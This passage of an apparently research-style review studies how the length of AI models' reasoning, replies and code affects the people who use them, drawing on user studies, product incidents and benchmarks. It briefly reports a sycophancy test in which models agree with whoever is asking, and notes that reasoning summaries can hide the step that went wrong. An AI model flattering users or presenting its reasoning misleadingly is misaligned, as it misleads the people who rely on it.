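| Reasoning text | Could follow each step | Consistent with the facts | Mental demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1's original reasoning | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Traces built by a program | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

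The raters judged clarity and did not have to find mistakes. A summary can seem easy to follow because it leaves out the step that went wrong. Still, the ratings are consistent with the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, in which people did have to find mistakes. Both suggest that text that helps a model can be hard for people to follow.

If so, it makes sense to give the model and the reader different texts. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a model to solve problems, then train a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions so they are easy to check. Products that hide the reasoning and show a summary do something similar. A reader can then check whether the solution presented is sound, but not necessarily how the model arrived at it.

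### Benchmark scores and programmers' time

Models with higher benchmark scores can help users less than one would expect from their scores. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others used one of seven models from the CodeLlama and GPT families, either in a chat window or through autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. The newest model was GPT-4o, from 2024.

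Better models generally saved more time. People without AI took about 400 seconds per task. People were 78 seconds faster with the GPT-3.5 models, 64 seconds faster with the larger CodeLlama models, and 10 seconds slower with the smaller CodeLlama models. Only the saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

But the time savings didn't grow in proportion to the scores. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, the larger CodeLlama chat model scored 19% higher than the smaller one, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Mozannar and colleagues also found no clear difference in speed between users of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, though the GPT-4o users joined the study later and weren't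 randomly assigned.

Length may have contributed to this gap. Participants complained about the time it took to read large blocks of text, and one suggested that the chat assistant should "get rid of all explanations" unless the user wanted them. But HumanEval tests whether code works, so explanations wouldn't have raised the models' scores. Some participants also complained about slow replies. In addition, the models in the study couldn't see the task unless the participant described it, whereas a benchmark gives them the task directly. The experiment doesn't measure how much each problem contributed.

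Participants' preferences were a poor guide to the time saved. They accepted 5% of the larger CodeLlama model's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's. They also rated the larger model less helpful, although people who used it finished tasks faster.

In the study's one direct experiment on length, the researchers gave each suggestion from the autocomplete models a random maximum length, from 10 to 120 tokens. They released the data and suggest using it to learn when a model should stop writing. Some participants found large chunks of code overwhelming, but others complained about suggestions that broke off in the middle of a function, so the best limit probably depends on where the code naturally ends.

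### When explanation helps

Longer explanations seem most useful when readers can check the steps themselves. Anyone can check an explanation of the problem about Shawna's father by comparing each line with the question and redoing the multiplication. Many of the people who read explanations of MMLU answers didn't know the subject, so longer explanations gave them more reasons to believe an answer but no way to check those reasons. The same explanation of a physics answer could help a physics student find a mistake and make readers who don't know physics more confident in the wrong answer.

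Novices may also need detail that an expert would skip. Someone with bleach in their eye needs to be told to rinse for 15 minutes, which an eye specialist already knows. A beginning programmer might want the explanations that participants in *The RealHumanEval* found tiresome. One programmer in the Stack Overflow study liked ChatGPT's style because its answers seemed meant to teach.

A model can greatly help people who are still learning a subject. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. The students benefited despite any extra text they had to read. But the trial compared access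 with no access, so the name of the disease alone might have helped as much as a page of reasoning. Measuring whether the students learned to make the diagnosis themselves would take a later test without the model.

Few of these studies isolate the effect of length. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations for the same answers, but mainly measured trust. A direct test of usefulness would randomly assign people longer or shorter explanations of the same answer and measure their success on a real task. If 50% of people succeed with one version and 60% with the other, and each person does one task, the test would need nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need to include both experts and beginners and report their results separately, because an average could hide a benefit to one and harm to the other.

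## Records from deployed products and workplaces

Companies sometimes come close to running such a test on real work when they change how much a deployed product writes. The clearest case is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which a Claude model reads files, runs commands and edits code.

### A word limit in Claude Code

Between these actions, known as tool calls, the model writes short messages about what it has found and plans to do next. It finishes with a reply that describes the result. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an attempt to shorten both. A new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before each conversation. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required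 more detail.

Anthropic introduced the limit on 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. It was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse, and as part of that work it removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

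The most likely explanation is that the model uses its messages between tool calls as notes. Suppose it is fixing a bug in how a program handles dates. After reading six files, it writes that the program converts dates in two places and ignores time zones in one of them. That sentence stays in the conversation, so the model can use it when it edits the code ten steps later. Twenty-five words are enough for one such finding, but not for three findings and the reasons for ruling out a fourth. Written steps help with a long calculation in the same way, but here the user also sees the text and might take it for commentary.

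The evidence is thin. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its size or say whether the 3% means percentage points. When a company runs many evaluations, one score may fall by chance, although this is less likely when two models both do worse. Anthropic also says the limit hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. The same instruction also limited the length of final replies, so it isn't clear which limit lowered the quality. A final reply comes after the code is finished, so it can affect only later requests in the same conversation.

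An instruction to be brief may change what a model does as well as what it writes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports one Reddit user's theory that the words "short and concise" led the model to skip re-reading its source material. The user also said that similar instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced removing the limit. One person's impression is weak evidence, though InfoQ treats the success of the user's workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. A better test would hide the model's messages from the user but keep them in the model's record of the conversation. If quality held up, the text itself was helping the model do the task.

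A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had accidentally tested the opposite case, in which the model received no instruction to write less but could no longer read most of what it had written. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old hidden reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made the program keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Users found the model forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. This is more direct evidence that a model relies on its earlier text, though it concerns hidden reasoning and rests on users' reports.

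Those reports began in early March, so the word limit can't explain most of them. Anthropic attributes others to its decision on 4 March to lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed that decision on 7 April after users said they would rather wait for better work. Most users had kept the medium setting even after Anthropic added notices that they could change it, so those who complained may not have been representative.

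None of this measured how the word limit affected programmers. If a programmer gives Claude Code 50 tasks a week and it succeeds at 30, a 3% drop would mean about one fewer success a week. If the limit also removed 200 words of reading per task, it would save the programmer about 40 minutes a week at an ordinary reading speed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how long a failed task takes to fix and how much of the text the programmer would have read.

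Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7's verbosity "makes it smarter on hard problems" but uses more output tokens. This is the developer's judgement, and Anthropic gives no figures to support it. Output tokens include hidden reasoning, so the remark may not be about the text that users read.

### What developers do about length

Anthropic says it made Opus 4.7 less wordy through training, the prompt and changes to the product's display. It doesn't say whether the training used a length penalty or some other method. This complicates the training claim, because one part of a company's training can make answers longer while another makes them shorter.

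OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) announced a "verbosity" setting with the values low, medium (the default) and high. It is separate from the setting for reasoning effort, so a programmer can ask for long hidden reasoning and a short reply. Explicit instructions take priority over the verbosity setting. If a user asks for a five-paragraph essay, the model should write five paragraphs at any setting, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter.

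OpenAI illustrates the setting with three answers to "why is the sky blue?", of roughly 90, 95 and 265 words. The low answer explains the blue in its first 43 words, then adds unrequested detail about violet light and sunsets. The high answer also covers haze, polarised sunglasses and the sky on Mars. A curious reader might enjoy all of this, but someone who wanted a one-sentence answer would have to ask for one even at the lowest setting.

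A programmer complained on OpenAI's forum that the low verbosity setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 (*Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*). The discussion includes what appears to be the model's hidden configuration, which sets low, medium and high to 1, 2 and 5 on a ten-point scale. If that is accurate, low and medium are almost the same request, which would fit the lengths of the answers about the sky. Like the Reddit user's complaint about too much brevity, this is an anecdote. People who are content with the length of their answers rarely post, so such complaints don't show whether answers are more often too long or too short.

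OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, sets the goal of making models that are useful, safe and suited to the needs of users and developers. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours. A model can follow that rule with a long answer or a short one, depending on what the user seems to need.

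The GPT-5 announcement also contains evidence against a simple link between length and scores. GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, compared with 69.1% for OpenAI's earlier o3. It used 22% fewer output tokens and 45% fewer tool calls than o3 at high reasoning effort. Earlier experiments found that more reasoning can help a given model, but a better model may need less reasoning.

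### How much released models write

Borisov and colleagues applied their measure of excess characters to 76 models available at the end of 2025. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts: 60 unclear or nearly empty messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. They took each model's median excess in each group, then averaged the three medians so that every group counted equally. These are some of the results:

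| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.5 | 63 | 616 | 253 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
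| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest and weakest model in the table, wrote the least, but length didn't rise steadily in newer models. OpenAI's models became much wordier with GPT-4 Turbo, then less wordy. GLM, a family of Chinese models, went from the highest average length of all 76 models to the fourth lowest within two updates. Across the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones were slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date would account for only about 4% of the variation in length, and a correlation that weak could be due to chance.

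A strong model doesn't have to be wordy on simple requests. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the most capable models of their time, and both ranked in the shortest sixth. The rapid changes within one model family suggest that developers can control how long answers to simple requests are.

Hidden reasoning didn't reliably lengthen the visible reply either. Turning it on changed the average for Claude Opus 4.5 only from 97 to 99 characters. It halved the excess for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 426 to 215, and tripled the excess for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, from 267 to 800.

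The excess is small for most models. At an ordinary reading speed, the median excess takes about four seconds to read for Claude Opus 4.5, about nine for Gemini 3 Pro and about a minute for GLM-4.5. A reader can skip some of that if the answer comes first. The medians don't reflect occasional very long replies. When the whole prompt was the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash's reply covered a science-fiction novel, the element molybdenum, rainbows, baseball, Spider-Man and computer character codes, then ended with a question about what the user wanted.

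Extra text can also introduce errors. When asked for the smallest planet in the solar system, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then falsely added that Pluto is larger than Mercury, with a diameter of 2,377 km. A benchmark that marks only the answer would give this reply full marks, but a student who copied the whole reply into an essay would repeat the error about Pluto.

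Some of the excess is useful, though. When Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica as the world's largest desert, it explained that deserts are defined by low rainfall or snowfall, not heat. Many people expect the Sahara and might have taken "Antarctica" alone for a mistake. The researchers set the minimal answers through their own review, not by watching users, so the benchmark measures departures from a reasonable guess about what people need. Because it doesn't score correctness, it also can't show whether the wordier models were more accurate.

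### The same questions in a chat window

Borisov and colleagues sent their prompts without a system prompt through an API, which lets software use a model directly. Most people use the models in a chat window, where the company adds its own instructions. InfoQ quotes a commenter who objected that Anthropic had changed Claude Code's system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. If so, published scores may not apply to the products people use.

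Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. Between March and May 2026, they asked each question five times by each route, sending the paired requests within seconds of each other. They opened a new chat for every question, turned off memory, and turned off web search where they could. The same software scored both sets of replies.

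Across nine benchmarks, the seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat window, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 5.6. Every system did better through the API, and the gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The difference varied greatly by test. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the chat window. GPT-5.3 Instant did three points better in the chat window on HellaSwag, which asks how a description continues.

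The largest average difference, almost 12 points, came from a test of sycophancy, which describes a personal dispute from each side and checks whether the model agrees with whoever is asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the chat window. The average difference across the other eight tests was about 2.4 points. That is a modest loss for someone with an ordinary factual question, but it can change a close ranking. On MMLU, where all the systems scored within a few points of each other, the API ranking was almost no help in predicting the chat window ranking.

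Wang and colleagues could not identify the cause. When they added system prompts that had circulated publicly as the companies' own, the typical difference only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they count differences in either direction.) Changing the randomness of the output didn't significantly affect accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning did in only one of eight comparisons. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies may serve a slightly different model in the chat window.

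Length might play some part, since the Claude Code case suggests that instructions about length can lower a score. But adding system prompts didn't close the gap, which counts against that explanation. The marking software also coped with longer or more decorated chat replies, finding an answer in 99.9% of cases and agreeing with human checkers on 98.7% of the replies they reviewed. The comparison is therefore evidence about whether scores carry over to products, and gives no reason to blame verbosity. Because it measures benchmark accuracy by both routes, it also can't show how much the lower scores matter to users.

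### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programmers can also judge an answer by whether they would add it to their project. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix issues from open-source projects, and an issue counts as solved if the model's change passes automated tests. In real projects, a programmer submits the change as a pull request, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to accept it.

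METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed some human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

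METR uses that 68% to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewers. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 changes pass the tests and maintainers approve 24. METR divides 24% by 0.68, which gives about 35%, and compares that with the test score of 60%. In METR's results, the adjusted approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

Verbosity plays a small and uncertain part in these rejections. Maintainers gave a main reason for each one: the change didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality included wordy code and ignoring the project's conventions, and METR doesn't count wordy code separately. Rejections for code that didn't work have nothing to do with length. Wordy code is also a different problem from a wordy explanation, since programmers may have to maintain the code for years.

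METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after feedback. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. The difference between test scores and approval may well be smaller now.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works. METR checked 27 issues for such cases and found a wrongly rejected solution in only one. The tests in its sample were far more often too lenient than too strict.

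### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring useful work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

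The sixteenfold rise in 13 months is evidence that models' practical ability can improve along with their benchmark scores. The projects call for finished work that a client could use, so a long explanation wouldn't make up for a bad result. But the index doesn't measure how much the agents write or how long a client would take to check their work, so it doesn't show whether shorter replies would have made the same models even more useful.

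Anthropic also reports two kinds of score for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, and they rank the models differently. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 met almost the same share of the rubric, 61.8% and 61.2%, but in head-to-head comparisons Opus was rated 1,800 and Gemini 1,611. On the usual scale for such ratings, Opus would win about three comparisons in four. Something the rubric missed must have separated them, perhaps judgement, presentation or length, but the scores alone can't show which.

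### More code for people to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses workplace records to examine what happens when AI produces more than people can easily read. It follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal for each engineer to use AI to double their number of accepted pull requests within a year. The company paid for the AI tools and set no limits on their use.

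It came close to the target in April 2026, the tenth month. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after the developer started using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

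The added pull requests were larger than before, and more of them contained new features and bug fixes. Each reviewer had to review about twice as many. If each one was also 20% longer, a reviewer would have 2.4 times as much code to read in the same working day. People coped partly by reading less. Automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

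The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of follow-up fixes. Lighter review therefore caused no visible damage during the study, although some problems, such as code that nobody on the team understands, could take longer to appear. The company's measure of success included the extra output but not the extra work for reviewers.

This resembles the complaint about long answers, because writing takes less effort and readers have more to read. But most of the added code was presumably wanted, since it fixed bugs and added features. The study measures the burden of having more code, and He and colleagues don't say how much of the code was longer than it needed to be.

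In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

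| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Lines of code increased far more, to 17.3 times the earlier number, which suggests that the average commit contained about six times as many lines as before. Some of the extra lines may be padding, such as repeated code or unnecessary comments, and some may come from programmers attempting larger changes. Line counts don't distinguish between the two, so they are at most weak evidence of verbosity.

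Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what that implies, take a single stage that combines code, C, and human effort, H, with equal weight:

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If C and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling both would double output, but doubling only the code raises it to about 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it only to 1.26, and adding even more would not raise it noticeably further.

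Time spent reading is part of that human effort. If shorter code or clearer explanations let a reviewer get through twice as many changes, the gain could be larger than from doubling the amount of code again. The estimate doesn't test this, because it covers all the human work between writing code and releasing it, including deciding what to build.

More software also didn't lead to more use. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play, and very little on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't yet tell whether the additional apps are worse or people need more time to find them. Neither explanation depends on how wordy the models' answers were.
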